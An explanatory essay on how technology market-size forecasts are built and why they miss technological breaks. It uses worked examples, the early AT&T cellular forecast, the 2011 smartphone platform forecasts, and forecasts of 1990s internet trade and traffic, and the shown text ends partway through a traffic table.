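# Why industry market-size forecasts miss technological breaks, and how to tell

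## What a market-size forecast is and how a technology can break it

A market-size forecast is a published estimate of the yearly sales, units or users of a product category in some future year. Research firms, consultancies and banks publish them for nearly every technology on sale and for many that are not yet sold. The headline usually gives a figure for the latest year, a larger figure for five or ten years later, and the annual growth rate between them. These figures depend on a series of choices about what to count and what to assume, and a new technology can invalidate any of them.

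### Who makes the forecasts and who relies on them

Research firms such as Gartner and IDC sell forecasts of technology markets along with other research. Gartner's research and advice segment, which includes its forecasts, brought in $5.1 billion in 2025. Heads of IT departments and their teams account for more than three quarters of the value of its contracts. In a separate breakdown by industry, Gartner told its shareholders that technology vendors accounted for a little under a quarter of contract value in 2024, so some forecast buyers sell into the market the forecast covers.

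Gartner says clients use its forecasts to check their own and to validate business plans. IDC offers its forecasts to technology vendors to help them find opportunities and plan growth. A chipmaker deciding whether to add a production line may well start from such a forecast.

Investors see the same numbers in a prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026) lists 41 sources of market data, from suppliers including McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group, IDC, Omdia, Euromonitor and Grand View Research. SpaceX states that it commissioned none of them, the sort of disclosure that the law firm Cooley recommends in its drafting guide, *Market, Industry, and Other Data*. SpaceX also cautions investors against relying too heavily on the market sizes it quotes.

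### How a forecaster builds one

A market-size forecast starts with the market boundary, the rule for which products and payments count. Research firms call their version a taxonomy. In a hypothetical market for electric cargo bikes sold to businesses in one country, someone has to decide whether to count bikes that couriers rent by the hour, spare batteries, and bikes that households buy for the school run. These seemingly clerical decisions determine what the forecast can include.

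The base year is the latest year with an estimated actual figure. A University of Waterloo teaching note gives three ways to measure a market's size: add up sellers' revenue, add up buyers' spending, or count units. Technology research firms often add up revenue. Futurum starts with named vendors' revenue and works up to the whole market. ITCandor tracks more than 190 suppliers, and when a company's financial quarters don't match the calendar, it approximates a calendar quarter by adding about two thirds of one financial quarter to a third of the next. The base-year figure is therefore an estimate, and the method paper for IDC's *Worldwide Wallet*, a dataset on technology spending by supplier, has a section headed "Why Estimates and Not Actuals?"

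The forecaster then picks the growth drivers, the factors that will push the market up or hold it back, and makes an assumption about each. In its forecast of the personal computer market for 2025 to 2029, IDC (2025) named two drivers (the replacement of ageing machines and the move to Windows 11) and two inhibitors (economic uncertainty and labour volatility). That list is sensible for a product this old, but all four factors affect an existing market, and the model leaves out any driver that nobody thinks of.

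Projection turns the assumptions into yearly figures. Gartner's standard forecasts show two years of history and five of projection. The simplest way to project is trend extrapolation, which *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) describes as fitting a line or curve to past data and extending it. Its success depends on choosing a suitable curve, but almost any curve will fit two or three early data points. Firms also revise their forecasts. IDC, for example, publishes "Forecast Update" documents, which set out a changed forecast and the changed assumptions behind it.

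Last, the publisher condenses the result into a compound annual growth rate (CAGR), the constant yearly rate that would carry the base-year figure to the forecast figure. With base-year figure B, forecast figure F and n years between them:

CAGR = (F ÷ B)^(1/n) − 1

Amazon's *Amendment No. 5 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (1997) cites a forecast by the research firm Euromonitor that worldwide book sales would rise from $82 billion in 1996 to $90 billion in 2000. That is growth by a factor of 1.098 over four years. The fourth root is about 1.024, so the compound annual growth rate (CAGR) is about 2.4%.

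The compound annual growth rate (CAGR) does not show the path between the two end points, and it is sensitive to small base years. Outside sellers made 3% of the merchandise sales on Amazon's site in 1999, or roughly $50 million, and about $160 billion in 2018, which is a CAGR of 53%. Rounding the base to the nearest $0.1 billion, as a table in billions would, lowers the rate to 47%. Errors in the rate also compound. A market that grows at 58% a year instead of 48% ends up 39% larger after five years and 92% larger after ten.

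### Top-down and bottom-up

One of the two basic ways to estimate the future figure is top-down sizing, which takes a share of existing spending. Suppose businesses in the cargo-bike country spend $10 billion on delivery vans in 2025, this spending grows by 3% a year to $11.6 billion in 2030, and the forecaster guesses that cargo bikes will take 6% of it. The 2030 cargo-bike market is then about $700 million.

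Bottom-up sizing estimates how many units customers will buy and multiplies that by the price. Suppose 500,000 businesses deliver locally and 30% of them will each use two cargo bikes by 2030, which makes 300,000 bikes in use. If a bike lasts five years, businesses buy 60,000 a year, and at $6,000 each the market is $360 million. The first calculation gives nearly twice as much, though both are reasonable. From 2025 sales of $50 million, the published CAGR would be 69% by the first method and 48% by the second.

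Part of the gap comes from price. A bike costs much less than the van it replaces, so moving 6% of deliveries to bikes moves less than 6% of the money. A top-down figure cannot exceed the spending it starts from, so it works poorly for a product that creates new spending. A bottom-up figure has no such limit, but it depends on a count of buyers and a price that nobody has yet observed. The labels are unreliable in practice. ITCandor and Futurum both add up vendors' revenue, but ITCandor calls its method top-down, while Futurum contrasts its own with top-down methods.

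SpaceX's prospectus uses both bottom-up and top-down estimates. It puts the company's total addressable market (TAM), the revenue it could make if it won every possible customer, at $28.5 trillion. *SpaceX's galaxy math* (Axios, 2026) compares this with US gross domestic product, which is only slightly larger. *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reconstructs the component estimates. The $870 billion estimate for home broadband is bottom-up. About 1.75 billion households paying about $42 a month would bring in close to that amount, though the $42 is the analyst's inference. The same analysis cites an Omdia projection of $440 billion to $470 billion for all fixed broadband revenue worldwide in 2030, about half the prospectus's $870 billion. The largest component, $22.7 trillion for business applications of AI, is top-down and starts from the size of the whole digital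 economy.

SpaceX gives no year for the total. An addressable market is an upper limit, and without a date or a rate of adoption nobody can judge it right or wrong. Readers often mistake it for a forecast.

### Breaks, and the curves behind them

A discontinuity, or break, is a change in a market's growth, make-up or boundary that was not part of its earlier trend. Forecasters have long known that breaks matter but have done little about them. Collopy and Armstrong (1992), in *Expert Opinions About Extrapolation and the Mystery of the Overlooked Discontinuities*, surveyed 100 people who had given talks at a forecasting conference, and 49 replied. Of those with an opinion, 92% agreed that abrupt changes affect how accurate different extrapolation methods are. Collopy and Armstrong also searched the indexes of 28 forecasting books and found that almost all of them, including one by Armstrong,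 did not cover the subject. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the books came from Armstrong's shelves and an index is a crude guide to a book's contents. It is also more than thirty years old.

A break can change a market's level or its trend, and the difference matters for anyone holding a five-year forecast. If a market that adds 10 units a year jumps once by 50 and then carries on as before, the old forecast is 50 short every year. If it starts to add 30 a year instead, the forecast is 20 short in the first year, 40 in the second and 60 in the third. Trend breaks are also harder to recognise, even in hindsight. Two raters who independently sorted past series agreed on 91% of the calls about level and 81% of those about trend.

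In technology markets a break often comes out of a gradual process whose early stretch gives little hint of the rest. One such process is adoption. A diffusion curve, or S-curve, describes a path that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off near a ceiling. Its simplest form is the logistic curve:

N(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

In the logistic curve N = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), N is the number of adopters in year t, K is the ceiling, r is the speed of adoption and m is the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling. Suppose households adopt cargo bikes along this curve, with K at 10 million, r at 1 and m at 2030. The number of households that own one is 67,000 in 2025, 180,000 in 2026 and 474,000 in 2027. A forecaster in 2027 who extends the latest growth rate predicts about 60 million in 2032, six times the ceiling. Extending the latest yearly increase instead gives 1.9 million. The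 curve gives 8.8 million, so the first forecast is about seven times too high and the second is less than a quarter of the correct figure.

The curve also counts owners, not sales. First-time purchases on this curve peak around 2030 and then fall, so a maker that treats the boom years as a trend will build too much capacity. Tsai and colleagues list other common S-curves, such as the Gompertz and Bass curves, which bend differently. Tests on past data can show how well each one predicts.

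Falling cost is the other process. A learning curve, also called Wright's law, is the regularity that unit cost falls by a roughly fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

C(x) = C₁ × x^(−b)

The first unit costs C₁, and each doubling of x, the number of units made so far, multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, the cost drops by 20% per doubling. A bike that costs $6,000 when makers have built 100,000 would then cost about $2,000 after five doublings, when they have built 3.2 million.

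The two curves reinforce each other, since more people buy bikes as the price falls, and the added sales lower the price further. On the household curve, 2.3 million families buy their first bike in 2030. At $2,000 each, they spend $4.6 billion, about thirteen times the bottom-up forecast of $360 million, which counted only businesses.

### Four ways to miss

A forecast can get the level wrong. If 60% of the businesses adopt cargo bikes when the forecaster assumed 30%, sales are $720 million instead of $360 million. People usually mean this kind of error when they call a forecast bad.

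Timing errors look the same in the target year but have a different cause. If the household curve shifts two years later and nothing else changes, there are 1.2 million owners in 2030 instead of 5 million, so the forecast for that year is about four times too high. By 2035 the two curves are within 4% of each other. The forecaster understood the product and its ceiling but was wrong about the timing, and an investor who relied on the forecast could run out of money before adoption caught up.

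Some forecasts get the total right and the parts wrong. Suppose a forecast puts the cargo-bike market at $360 million in 2030, with $300 million from bikes and $60 million from battery subscriptions. The market does reach $360 million, but bikes bring in only $60 million and subscriptions bring in $300 million. The total is right, yet the bike makers who planned by the forecast are in trouble. These errors are easy to overlook because most people who go back to an old forecast check the total.

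The last way a forecast can fail is by drawing the market's boundary in the wrong place, and Amazon's 1997 prospectus is the standard example. Euromonitor's $90 billion may have been a good forecast of book sales, but it was useless for judging how large Amazon could grow. Amazon told its shareholders that in 2018 it sold $117 billion of its own merchandise and that outside sellers accounted for 58% of everything sold on the site. That puts the total near $280 billion, three times the forecast for worldwide book sales. Inflation explains some of the gap, and most of the rest is goods other than books. A boundary can also be too wide. Uber's 2019 prospectus claimed a $5.7 trillion market, which a columnist quoted by Axios reckoned included nearly every journey in 175 countries, even those on public transport.

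### Scoring the error

Percentage error is misleading for large forecasting misses. As a percentage of the outcome, a forecast of a positive quantity can be at most 100% too low but any amount too high. The ratio of outcome to forecast treats the two directions alike, and its logarithm gives an overestimate and an underestimate by the same factor equal size and opposite sign.

| Forecast | Outcome | Percentage error | Outcome ÷ forecast | Log₁₀ of ratio |
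|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | $10bn | 90% too low | 10 | +1 |
| $10bn | $1bn | 900% too high | 0.1 | −1 |
| $1bn | $2bn | 50% too low | 2 | +0.3 |
| $2bn | $1bn | 100% too high | 0.5 | −0.3 |

By percentage error the tenfold undershoot in the top row is a smaller mistake than the twofold overshoot in the bottom one. (Divide by the forecast instead of the outcome and the bias simply flips.)

The bias affects which forecasters look good. Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, showed that the mean absolute percentage error, the measure businesses use most, systematically selects methods whose predictions are too low. Suppose a market is equally likely to end at $100 million or $1 billion. Always forecasting $100 million gives an average error of 45%, always forecasting $316 million gives 142%, and always forecasting $1 billion gives 450%.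 The forecaster who never expects growth therefore scores best. Tofallis proposed instead using the logarithm of prediction divided by outcome (the inverse of the ratio in the table), and proved that fitting a model by least squares on that scale makes it predict the geometric mean, which is $316 million here.

The ratio ignores how much money is at stake, so a tenfold miss in a $10 million niche looks worse than a 20% miss in a trillion-dollar market. It is also meaningless if the outcome comes from a source that defined the market differently. The ratio should be reported with the length of the forecast, because the same ratio implies a larger yearly error over a shorter period. If the outcome is twice the forecast, the market's yearly growth factor was about 15% higher than assumed for a five-year forecast and about 7% higher for a ten-year one.

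## Mobile phones and smartphones: forecasts and outcomes

A forecast from the early 1980s put the number of US mobile phone subscribers in 2000 at 900,000. The actual number was about 109 million, or 121 times as many. In the usual account, the consultancy McKinsey wrote the forecast in 1980 for AT&T, then the dominant US telephone company, and AT&T gave up on mobile phones because of it. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* repeats this account and calls the prediction 99% wrong. RCR Wireless' *25 YEARS* (2008), a trade-press retrospective, gives 97 million subscribers for 2000 rather than 109 million. The two counts probably come from different months, since the number was rising quickly from the 86 million that the White House's *The Economic Impact of Third-Generation Wireless Technology* gives for the end of 1999.

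### Where the 900,000 came from

Accounts agree on the figure of 900,000 but disagree about who produced it. The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Will Buy McCaw Cellular for $12.6 Billion* (1993) attributes it to a study by an unnamed consultant. A year or so later, two marketing professors, Sheth and Sisodia, credited Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. Covell's company history, *AT&T Wireless Services, Inc*, describes it as a projection that AT&T filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that allocates radio spectrum. WatersTechnology and Truth on the Market's *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past* (2020) both name McKinsey and date the report to 1980. The newsletter So What? later turned the 900,000 into a worldwide forecast and attributed to McKinsey a list of reasons for it, including bulky handsets and poor batteries.

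These versions could all be partly true. A consultant may have written the study, Bell Labs may have used it, and AT&T may have passed the number to the FCC. But all are secondhand, and the oldest dates from more than ten years after the event. It is reasonable to believe that AT&T had a forecast of 900,000 US subscribers in about 1980 or 1981, and plausible but unproven that McKinsey wrote it.

AT&T also had a much higher estimate. From 1979 it ran a trial in Chicago with 2,000 paying customers. Davis reports in *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*, a case study written with the help of AT&T veterans, that the industry's standard estimate of market potential, 2% of the population, came from the trial's results. With about 230 million Americans at the time, that was 4.6 million people, five times the famous forecast but still far too low.

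### Did the forecast drive AT&T out?

AT&T lost its mobile business on 1 January 1984, when a settlement with the Justice Department broke up the company. The government had sued in 1974 over AT&T's monopoly, and in January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies. Its chairman, Charles Brown, says in *Questions and Answers with the Three Major Figures of Divestiture* that the settlement was the least bad of his alternatives, which included court orders policing how AT&T's divisions dealt with each other.

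Mobile phones seem to have been an afterthought in the AT&T settlement. Michael Altschul, a lawyer on the government's side, told Gregson in an interview for *Breaking Ma Bell* that the settlement did not mention them. When a reporter asked about them at the press conference, the AT&T executives conferred and answered that the local companies would get them. Davis notes that the final judgment then classed cellular as a local service.

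Until then AT&T had acted as if it wanted the cellular business, which does not fit a decision in 1980 to drop the technology. It gave the FCC a design for a cellular system in 1971. In 1979 it told a House subcommittee that it would build 35 systems covering 70 cities within five years, and it set up a subsidiary to own such systems nationwide. Joey Wolff, the marketing director of AT&T's cellular division, told Gregson that the handover shocked her.

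On the other side, Charles Kennedy, who defended AT&T in the case, remembered the company as casual about cellular: "No one thought there was any future in this cellular stuff." The Los Angeles Times also wrote that the study had "apparently" persuaded executives to play down the business. Gregson records two rival theories, that AT&T traded the licences to strengthen itself elsewhere or that it assumed the government would never let it keep them. Low expectations probably help to explain why AT&T didn't fight for its licences, but not why it broke up.

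The same forecast had the opposite effect on Craig McCaw, who ran a small cable television company. According to Covell, McCaw saw AT&T's forecast of 900,000 subscribers in 1981 and applied for licences, which then sold for about $4.50 per resident of the area they covered. He used AT&T's data to project cash flows for his bankers and borrowed heavily to buy more. In 1989 his company paid $350 per resident for a rival's licences in several big cities. AT&T bought McCaw's company in 1994 for $11.5 billion. So a forecast that was 121 times too low was still high enough to make the licences look cheap, at least to a buyer who considered what it would cost him to be wrong.

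### The forecasts that followed

Commercial service began in Chicago in October 1983, and forecasters soon had real customers to count. Early in 1984 Donald Porter, the marketing director of Telephone and Data Systems, predicted more than 2 million US subscribers by the end of the century. According to RCR Wireless, this sounded boastful at the time. That August Leinster (1984), in the *Fortune* article *Mobile phones*, expected nearly a million by 1990. Both figures were meant to be cautious, since Porter said "over" 2 million and Leinster assumed that prices would not fall, which he called unlikely.

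By 1987, when the industry passed a million subscribers, the market research firm Compucon had surveyed 27 new systems and found that after six months they had 14% more subscribers than forecast. It raised its projections, but Davis's table of the new projections shows that its method had changed little. For the three largest markets, Compucon forecast an average of 21,200 subscribers per system after one year and 90,900 after five, with about 16,000 to 19,000 added each year in between. The forecast growth was nearly linear, although the industry was in the early part of an S-curve.

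In 1993, when the industry turned ten, analysts joked about these early forecasts and made new ones. They predicted 25 million subscribers by 1997, and that 13% to 19% of people in the top few markets would subscribe by 2004. RCR Wireless' *15 YEARS OF CELLULAR SERVICE SHOWS WHAT HAS CHANGED AND WHAT HASN'T* (1999) says the new forecasts "underestimated the market just as severely". The United States passed 25 million subscribers in about 1995, according to the telecoms forecasters Vanston and Rogers, and by 2002 nearly half of all Americans had a mobile phone.

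The 1993 forecasters missed by a factor of about two, but their miss was just as severe because they were looking only four years ahead. The last column of this table accounts for the length of each forecast by showing how much the market's average yearly growth factor exceeded the one the forecast implied.

| Forecast of US subscribers | Target year | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome ÷ forecast | Excess per year |
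|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study for AT&T, about 1980 | 2000 | 0.9m | 109m | 121 | 27% |
| Porter, 1984 | 2000 | 2m | 109m | 55 | 28% |
| Leinster, 1984 | 1990 | 1m | 5.3m | 5.3 | 32% |
| Analysts, 1993 | 1997 | 25m | 55m | 2.2 | 22% |
| Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette, 1998 | 2008 | 183m | 266m | 1.5 | 4% |

On this measure RCR Wireless was about right. The 1993 analysts had ten years of data, but their forecast was only a little more accurate per year than the forecast of 900,000. They underestimated the growth rate. The Christian Science Monitor's *McCaw Cellular Is the Prize AT&T Has Been Striving For* puts the market at 16 million customers in 1993, so their forecast of 25 million for 1997 implied growth of only 12% a year. Sheth and Sisodia report that the market grew by 32% in 1992 and 46% in 1993. The analysts were assuming that growth would fall to about a quarter of its 1993 rate,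 just after it had sped up. The market actually grew by about 36% a year.

The forecast in the last row comes from an investment bank, whose research director said the bank had once again had to revise its forecast upward (Gregson, 1999). The revised forecast was still too low, though by then adoption was far enough along to leave less room for a large error.

These five forecasts are hardly a fair sample, because people writing anniversary articles look for embarrassing ones. But official bodies also said that forecasts had been too low. The FCC wrote in 1995 that when it planned the licences in 1981, nobody had predicted how popular the service would become. The OECD counted 293 million mobile subscribers in its member countries in June 1999 and said that growth was still exceeding most past projections.

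### What the forecasters assumed

Many early estimates rested on a guess that 1% or 2% of people would ever subscribe. That guess was sensible at 1984 prices. Leinster reported that a car phone cost about $2,500 with installation, and the only portable phone cost more than $4,000. In Chicago, service cost $22 a month plus 22 to 38 cents a minute.

Prices then fell much further than people expected, partly because phone companies began selling handsets at a loss, or giving them away, and earning the money back through service contracts. Sheth and Sisodia found that by the mid-1990s the cheapest portables cost less than $100. The average subscriber's monthly bill had fallen from $197 in 1985 to about $70. Some people had expected a mass market if prices dropped. John Roach, who ran the electronics retailer Tandy, told Leinster that most goods reach the mass market only below $1,000, and he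 thought phones might get there within two years.

The size of the phone mattered as much as its price. Cellular was designed for cars, with a radio in the boot and a handset on the dashboard. *A Brief History of Mobile Communications* points out that someone who called a car phone was calling a vehicle, much as they might call an office. A pocket phone belongs to a person, so a forecaster who counted business drivers was counting the wrong thing. The same kind of boundary error made Euromonitor's book forecast useless for sizing Amazon. Martin Cooper, who worked on Motorola's first portable phones, used to say that more than half of all cellular phones would be portable within five years of launch. He told RCR Wireless that people laughed at him, but that it happened sooner.

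The forecasters also had good reason to worry about capacity and cost. Before cellular, New York had 12 radio channels for mobile phones, a few hundred subscribers, and a waiting list of at least 2,000. Cellular systems ease this shortage by dividing a city into small cells, so that the same channel can carry different calls a few miles apart. But the FCC kept cutting the spectrum for each system, from 64 MHz in its 1970 plan to 20 MHz in its 1982 rules. AT&T estimated that the reduction raised the cost of serving each user from about $650 to about $1,600, not counting the phone.

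Digital transmission later fitted three calls into the space of one, which cut the cost per user by a factor of about three. The FCC also released more spectrum and let in more competitors, which made a large difference because until the mid-1990s each area had only two cellular companies. Government auditors found in 1993 that the two charged nearly the same prices in at least two thirds of areas. New networks launched after the 1995 spectrum auction, and price wars followed. A forecaster in 1993 could have known that new licences were coming, since the FCC was already planning them, but could not have estimated their effect from the growth figures of a two-company market.

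Finally, the forecasters expected business customers. The Chicago trial, the best market test available, was designed to predict how far cellular would spread among different types of business. That focus was too narrow. According to Sheth and Sisodia, business users bought 71% of the cellular phones sold in the United States in 1988 and personal users 25%, but by 1994 personal users bought slightly more, 46.7% against 45.6%.

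These assumptions failed together. Families began to buy phones because phones had become cheap and small, and networks could carry their calls because capacity had grown. Correcting only one of the four assumptions would still have left a forecast far too low.

### Smartphones in 2011

Forecasters of smartphones in 2011 had a much easier job because people had bought about 300 million of them in 2010, and IDC and Gartner counted sales every quarter by operating system. Google's Android ran on phones from many manufacturers, and Apple's iOS ran only on iPhones. Symbian was mainly Nokia's system, and Research In Motion made the BlackBerry. Microsoft, with about 4% of the market, had relaunched its system as Windows Phone in late 2010.

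In February 2011 Nokia, then the world's largest phone maker, announced that it would replace Symbian with Windows Phone. Within two months IDC and Gartner forecast that Windows Phone would be the second-largest platform in 2015, with about 20% of the market. Pyramid Research put it first, ahead of Android.

| Platform | Share in 2010 (Gartner) | IDC's forecast for 2015 | Gartner's forecast for 2015 | Actual share in 2015 |
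|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 23% | 45% | 49% | about 81% |
| iOS | 16% | 15% | 17% | about 16% |
| Windows Phone | 4% | 21% | 20% | about 2% |
| BlackBerry | 16% | 14% | 11% | under 1% |
| Symbian | 38% | 0.2% | 0.1% | close to zero |

The table shows that both firms got Apple's share almost exactly right and predicted that Symbian would vanish, but misjudged where its users would go. They gave roughly half of Symbian's 38% to Windows Phone, as if Nokia's customers would follow it to whatever software it chose next. They also expected BlackBerry to keep most of its share. Nearly all of those buyers went to Android, whose share ended up more than 30 points higher than either firm expected.

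Gartner's forecast for Windows Phone depended largely on a single event, Microsoft's alliance with Nokia. In September 2010, before the alliance, Gartner forecast that Microsoft would have 3.9% of the market in 2014. Seven months later it forecast 19.5% for 2015, and explained that it had raised the figure only because of the alliance. The two forecasts are for different years, but one extra year can't account for much of a fivefold increase. Microsoft's sales record didn't support the increase, since its share had been falling for years. Android's share had risen from about 4% to 23% in one year.

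Nokia had good reason to ally with Microsoft. It had factories, shops and a trusted name in nearly every country, which had decided who won in the older phone market. But by 2011 many buyers were choosing a phone for its apps, and app developers wrote for the platforms that already had the most users. Nokia's first Windows phones went on sale only at the end of that year. Microsoft bought Nokia's phone business in 2014 and wrote off $7.6 billion on it in 2015.

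The forecasts of total sales were much more accurate, though they were also too low. Gartner expected 1.1 billion smartphones in 2015 and later counted 1.42 billion, 1.3 times as many. In June 2011, IDC expected 982 million and later counted 1.43 billion, 1.5 times as many. Over four years, these misses come to about 7% and 10% a year, far less than the 22% of the 1993 cellular forecast. A company that sold screens to every phone maker could have planned quite well with Gartner's total, but a phone maker that committed to Windows would have relied on a forecast of 216 million Windows phones in a year when people bought about 27 million.

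## The internet: forecasts of online trade and traffic

In February 1993 the California research firm INPUT (1993) forecast that US spending on network services would grow from $9.1 billion in 1991 to $22.5 billion in 1997. The category covered online databases, news services, electronic mail and electronic data interchange (EDI). EDI is a standard format that companies' computers use to send each other orders and invoices, usually over private networks. INPUT advised vendors to offer data on CD-ROM and to prepare for multimedia. The internet appears in neither the report's table of contents nor its executive summary.

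### Forecasts made before the web

The forecast was good for the market it covered. INPUT's growth rate implied a market of about $14.2 billion in 1994, and its later estimate for that year was $13.8 billion. But INPUT made the forecast by asking vendors about their revenue and computing departments about their spending plans. Neither group was yet doing business on the web, which few people used before the browser Mosaic came out in 1993.

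Some people in the industry did notice the internet. In January 1993, *Predicting the online future* (Tenopir 1993) described it to professional database searchers as a major force in telecommunications, though this referred to the network and not the web that would soon run on it.

Forecasts of home use also missed the web. According to *Five facts about the growing demographics of the online world*, Americans would hold 5 million accounts with commercial services such as CompuServe and Prodigy in 1994, and that number would probably double within four years. The article also gave a rumoured figure of 10 to 20 million internet users worldwide, but projected growth only for the commercial services. By early 1998 Americans had about 20 million active home internet accounts, according to *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*, by AT&T researchers Coffman and Odlyzko.

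INPUT's *U.S. Network Services Market* (1995) forecast $31.6 billion for network services in 1999 and said the market's basic structure would not change. That total excluded internet spending, which INPUT projected separately. Its preliminary projection was that internet spending would grow from $1 billion worldwide in 1994 to $200 billion in 1999. The U.S. portion of the 1999 figure, $116 billion, was nearly four times the forecast for network services. The internet did not get its own chapter until INPUT's *U.S. Network Services Market, 1995-2000* (1996).

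INPUT's forecast of users was close. It expected 200 million internet connections worldwide by 1999, up from 24 million at the end of 1994, and a count on NetValley gives 195 million people online in August 1999. INPUT was less accurate on spending, expecting American home users to pay $25 billion in service fees in 1999. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, put home users' payments at about $15 billion in 2000, using numbers they considered slightly too high.

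Other forecasters had seen the web and still underestimated its growth. In 1995 the research firm Forrester projected 34.9 million internet users worldwide by 1998, but NetValley's count for September 1998 was 147 million. The count was 4.2 times the forecast after three years, or about 60% a year of unforeseen growth, which is a worse miss than any of the cellular forecasts. A writer named Schwartz, quoted in Elon University's collection of early internet predictions, complained in 1999 that such low numbers had let companies think they could safely wait.

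Part of the error was probably in the base-year figures. New Networks lists estimates of American internet use from 1995 and 1996. In September 1995 O'Reilly counted 5.8 million adults connected to the internet, and two months later Nielsen counted 37 million people with access to it. Connection and access are different measures, but a forecaster had to pick one of these numbers as a starting point.

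### Trillions in business trade

In April 1998 the US Commerce Department thought that online business-to-business purchases could reach $300 billion by 2002, AP reported. Early in 2000 Gartner forecast that this trade would grow worldwide from $145 billion in 1999 to $7.29 trillion in 2004, according to Datamation. That is a fiftyfold increase, or compound growth of 119% a year. Gartner expected $2.71 trillion of it to pass through online marketplaces, sites where many buyers and sellers in an industry meet.

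Forrester forecast that online trade between businesses would reach $2.7 trillion in 2004 in the United States alone, with marketplaces taking 53%. *eMarketplaces Will Lead US Business eCommerce To $2.7 Trillion In 2004* bases the forecast on a model of 13 supply chains and interviews with 80 purchasing, sales and marketing executives at Fortune 1,000 companies. More than 90% of firms described plans to buy and sell online, but such plans are weak evidence of how much trade will move online, and these were very large companies.

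MediaPost's *B2B Better Than Not 2B* (2001) reports a comparison by the research firm eMarketer of forecasts for worldwide e-commerce in 2004, including sales to consumers. The forecasts ranged from $963 billion (ActivMedia) to $4 trillion (Forrester), with IDC at $2.8 trillion and Goldman Sachs at $3.48 trillion. Gartner's forecast for trade between businesses alone was almost twice Forrester's.

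After the technology boom ended, Gartner cut its forecast for 2004 to $6 trillion in 2001 and added one of $8.5 trillion for 2005. Pinsent Masons reports that Gartner made the cut because WEFA, the forecasting firm that supplied its figures for total sales, expected the downturn to lower the value of worldwide sales by 16% by 2005. Gartner's 2000 forecast had assumed that 7% of $105 trillion in sales would move online. If WEFA's cut for 2004 was also about 16%, total sales would be $88 trillion, and $6 trillion is 6.8% of that. So Gartner seems to have revised the size of the economy and left its assumption about adoption almost unchanged.

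Gartner said that companies would be slower to give up EDI and that online marketplaces had disappointed. Its research director, Lauren Shu, told ClickZ, in *Economic Downturn Slows B2B Commerce*, that nobody should have been surprised when badly planned marketplaces collapsed. Gartner's new forecast still showed online trade more than doubling in both 2001 and 2002.

### What counts as online trade

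The best official count is in the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Stats*. In 2004 American manufacturers and wholesalers sold $1.82 trillion of goods electronically, about two thirds of the $2.7 trillion Forrester had forecast. On that comparison Forrester did fairly well for a five-year forecast of a new market.

The Census Bureau's figures included electronic data interchange (EDI) over private networks. Forrester counted only trade in which the buyer placed the final order over the internet, and Gartner also excluded private networks. EDI carried 85% of wholesalers' electronic sales in 2004. The closest figure for manufacturers is from mid-2000, when plants that took online orders mainly by EDI accounted for two thirds of electronic shipments, according to the Census Bureau. If that share still held in 2004, trade outside EDI came to about $330 billion for manufacturers and $120 billion for wholesalers,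 or $450 billion. Forrester's forecast was six times that. The $450 billion is a low estimate of internet trade because some EDI ran over the internet by then, but the Census Bureau described online business trade as relying overwhelmingly on private EDI systems.

| Forecast for 2004 | Forecast | US outcome with EDI | US outcome without EDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester: US business trade online | $2.7tn | $1.8tn | about $0.45tn |
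| Gartner: online business trade as a share of all sales worldwide | 7% | 10% | about 2.5% |
| Forrester: US online retail sales | $184bn | $71bn | $71bn |

Nobody measured worldwide online trade by Gartner's definition, so the table compares shares. The online share of American trade was above Gartner's forecast of 7% if EDI is included, and about a third of the forecast if it is not. Gartner counted EDI sent over the internet but left out private networks, which still carried most EDI, so the American share by its definition was probably below 7%. The United States was ahead of most countries online, so the worldwide share was probably lower still, which would make Gartner's forecast too high.

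Gartner also counted goods every time they changed hands. If a steelmaker sells $40 of steel to a chair maker, who sells the chair to a wholesaler for $100, who sells it to a shop for $130, Gartner's rule gives $270 of trade. Gross domestic product, which counts only the value each firm adds, gives $130. Gartner's method is defensible, and the Census Bureau's total also counts a chair twice if both the manufacturer and the wholesaler sell it electronically. But the method makes $7.29 trillion look very large beside any figure based on GDP, and it probably explains some of the gap between Gartner and the other firms. These totals are also not the revenue of internet companies, since a marketplace that handles a $100 chair earns only a fee.

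Online retail is a cleaner test because EDI hardly matters there. InternetNews' *Study* reports Forrester's 1999 forecast that Americans would buy $184 billion of goods online in 2004. The Census Bureau counted $71 billion. Forrester may have included travel, which the Census Bureau classes as a service, but all online sales by retailers and the service industries the bureau surveyed came to only $130 billion.

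Online marketplaces fell furthest short of the forecasts. Forrester's forecast of a 53% share implied about $1.4 trillion in marketplace trade. The Census Bureau's electronic sales figures leave out independent marketplaces, but in 2002 all wholesale agents and brokers, including these marketplaces, made about 10% of wholesale sales, online and offline. The same share of 2004 wholesale sales would be roughly $530 billion. EDI, which INPUT had predicted in 1993 would thrive, still carried most of the electronic trade.

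### Doubling every 100 days

Forecasts of internet traffic had a simpler problem, a lack of public data. Until the mid-1990s the US National Science Foundation paid for the main American backbone, the long-distance lines that join local networks, and published how much data it carried. Then commercial carriers took over and kept their figures private. CAIDA, a group that measures the internet, says there has been no real data since 1995.

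Coffman and Odlyzko estimated internet traffic from what the carriers did publish, such as traffic at the public points where networks exchange data. They found that it grew about 100% a year from 1990 to 1994, about 1,000% a year in 1995 and 1996, and about 100% a year from 1997. Dreazen attributed the burst to web browsers and flat monthly fees, which brought the public online (*Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, Wall Street Journal, 2002).

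Traffic did double every three or four months at the height of the burst, but later claims that it was still doing so were wrong. Doubling every 100 days multiplies traffic by 2^(365/100), or about 12.6, in one year, by 158 in two years, and by nearly 25,000 in four. The last column below applies that rate starting from the December 1996 estimate.

| December | Estimated US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | Doubling every 100 days from 1996 |
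|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1 | |
| 1992 | 4.4 | |
| 1994 | 16 | |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
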